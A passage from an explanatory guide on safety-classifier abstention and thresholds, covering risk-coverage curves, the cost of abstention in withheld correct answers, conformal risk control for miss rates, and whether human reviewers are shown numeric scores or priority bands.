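A risk-coverage curve shows what abstention achieves. Coverage is the share of cases the classifier decides itself, and risk is its error rate on those cases. To draw the curve, a company sorts labelled cases by confidence and calculates the error rate among the most confident 10%, the most confident 20% and so on. For the invented classifier with 1,000 verdicts and a calibration error of 0.062, some of the points are:

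| Lowest confidence accepted | Coverage | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | 40% | 10.0% |
| 0.86 | 60% | 13.3% |
| 0.75 | 80% | 17.5% |
| 0.65 | 90% | 20.0% |
| 0.55 | 100% | 21.8% |

Sending only the verdicts with a confidence score of 0.55 to human reviewers would reduce the error rate from 21.8% to 20.0%. The error rate never falls below 10%, because even among the most confident verdicts, one in ten is wrong.

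The curve depends only on the order of the confidence scores, so calibration cannot improve it. In the *Safety-Flag* tests, abstention helped least when a model's confidence poorly predicted its mistakes.

In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) simulated how many correct answers a model withholds when it abstains from factual questions to avoid errors. The model's confidence was well calibrated, 25% of its answers were wrong, and its AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones was 0.71. To reduce the error rate to 5%, the model had to withhold 52% of its correct answers.

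If the 5% refers to the answers the model still gives, then on 1,000 questions it goes from 750 right answers and 250 wrong ones to about 360 right and 19 wrong. It withholds the other 621, giving up 390 right answers to avoid 231 wrong ones.

A model with a higher AUROC withholds far fewer correct answers when it abstains. At an AUROC of 0.85, it would withhold about 28% of its correct answers, and at 0.95 or more, less than 5%. Yona and colleagues found that published AUROCs for realistic factual questions are mostly between 0.70 and 0.85.

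AUROC does not fully determine how many correct answers are lost in reducing the error rate, however. Suppose 42% of the wrong answers have a lower confidence than any right answer, and all the other answers have the same confidence. AUROC is again 0.71. Withholding those wrong answers loses no correct ones and reduces the error rate from 25% to 16%. It cannot be reduced further using confidence, because the remaining answers all have the same confidence. A company should therefore draw its own curve.

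When a safety classifier withholds a verdict, a person can still decide the case, but this takes reviewers' time. Where harm is rare, the company should plot the miss rate or the average loss instead of the error rate, because the error rate is low even for a classifier that never flags anything.

### A guarantee from conformal risk control

Conformal risk control, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2022, chooses a threshold that keeps an average loss below a chosen limit. It does not need calibrated scores. To keep the miss rate at or below a limit α, a company would do the following:

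1. Collect n harmful conversations that are representative of future ones.
2. For each possible threshold, count the number m of them that score below it and so go unflagged.
3. Choose the highest threshold for which (m + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

With 99 harmful conversations and a limit of 10%, m can be at most 9, so the company would set the threshold at the tenth-lowest score. The added 1 in the formula counts the next harmful conversation as a miss, which allows for the small sample. With fewer than nine harmful conversations, the method can't guarantee a miss rate of at most 10% unless the company flags everything. Guaranteeing at most 1% requires at least 99 harmful conversations.

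The method guarantees that the probability of missing the next harmful conversation is at most α, averaged over all the samples the company might have collected. With one particular sample of 99, the true miss rate could easily be anywhere from 5% to 17%. The general method works for any loss that has an upper limit and never increases as the system becomes more cautious. The miss rate qualifies, since lowering the threshold never adds misses. Precision can go up or down as the threshold falls, so the basic method does not cover it.

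The guarantee assumes exchangeability, which means the labelled conversations and the next one are equally likely to have arrived in any order. Random draws from unchanging traffic meet this assumption. It fails if attackers change their wording after the company sets the threshold, or if the company found its harmful examples through keyword searches that miss subtler cases.

Even when the assumption holds, meeting the guarantee may require flagging most conversations. A classifier with random scores, for example, would have to flag about 90% of them. A limit on the overall miss rate also allows much higher miss rates for some groups, such as speakers of one language, unless the company applies the method to each group separately. The guarantee covers harmful conversations as a whole, so it doesn't give the probability that a particular conversation scored 0.55 is harmful.

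### What to show the reviewer

A company must also decide whether reviewers see the score or only a band such as "medium priority". OpenAI's moderation model returns a yes-or-no flag and a score for each category, according to OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026). Google's Content Safety API, which OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind* recommends to developers, instead assigns images and videos a review priority, where a higher priority means abuse is more likely.

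A reviewer who has other evidence can do more with a numeric score than with a label such as "medium". Suppose a calibrated score of 0.55 is based only on the text, and the reviewer knows that the account has a recent complaint, which is three times as common among harmful cases as among harmless ones. If complaints are independent of the text within each class, the odds of harm rise from 1.22 to 3.67 and the probability rises to 79%. The reviewer could not calculate this from the label alone. Labels also hide large differences between scores. If "high" starts at 0.5, scores of 0.51 and 0.99 get the same label, while 0.49 and 0.51 get different ones.

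The argument for using bands instead of scores is that most people will read 0.55 as a 55% chance of harm, which is wrong for many classifiers. Two decimal places also suggest more precision than the evidence usually supports. When the supplier changes the model, a company can move the boundaries to keep each band's meaning constant. But some reviewers will take "medium" to mean moderately likely and others to mean moderately serious. Naming the band after the action, such as "read today", avoids this ambiguity. Bands also don't help reviewers distinguish between flagged conversations if nearly all of them fall in the same band.

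*Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* tested how non-experts used a classifier's predictions and found that calibration alone did not bring their decisions closer to the predictions. Decisions followed the predictions more closely when the researchers also adjusted the displayed figures for people's tendency to overweight small probabilities and underweight large ones. Participants did not report trusting the adjusted model more. Following a prediction more closely is an improvement only if the prediction is good. Trained safety reviewers may also behave differently from the participants.

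A company can reasonably show the score if it has checked the classifier's calibration on its own traffic. It can then add the evidence, such as "110 of the last 200 conversations with a score near this one were harmful". Without such a check, it is safer to show a band named after the required action, because the name doesn't imply a probability.

In either case, at least some reviewers should judge the conversation before they see the score or band. Their verdicts become the labels for the next calibration check. If reviewers who see 0.95 tend to answer "harmful" because of the number, the classifier will look better calibrated than it is.
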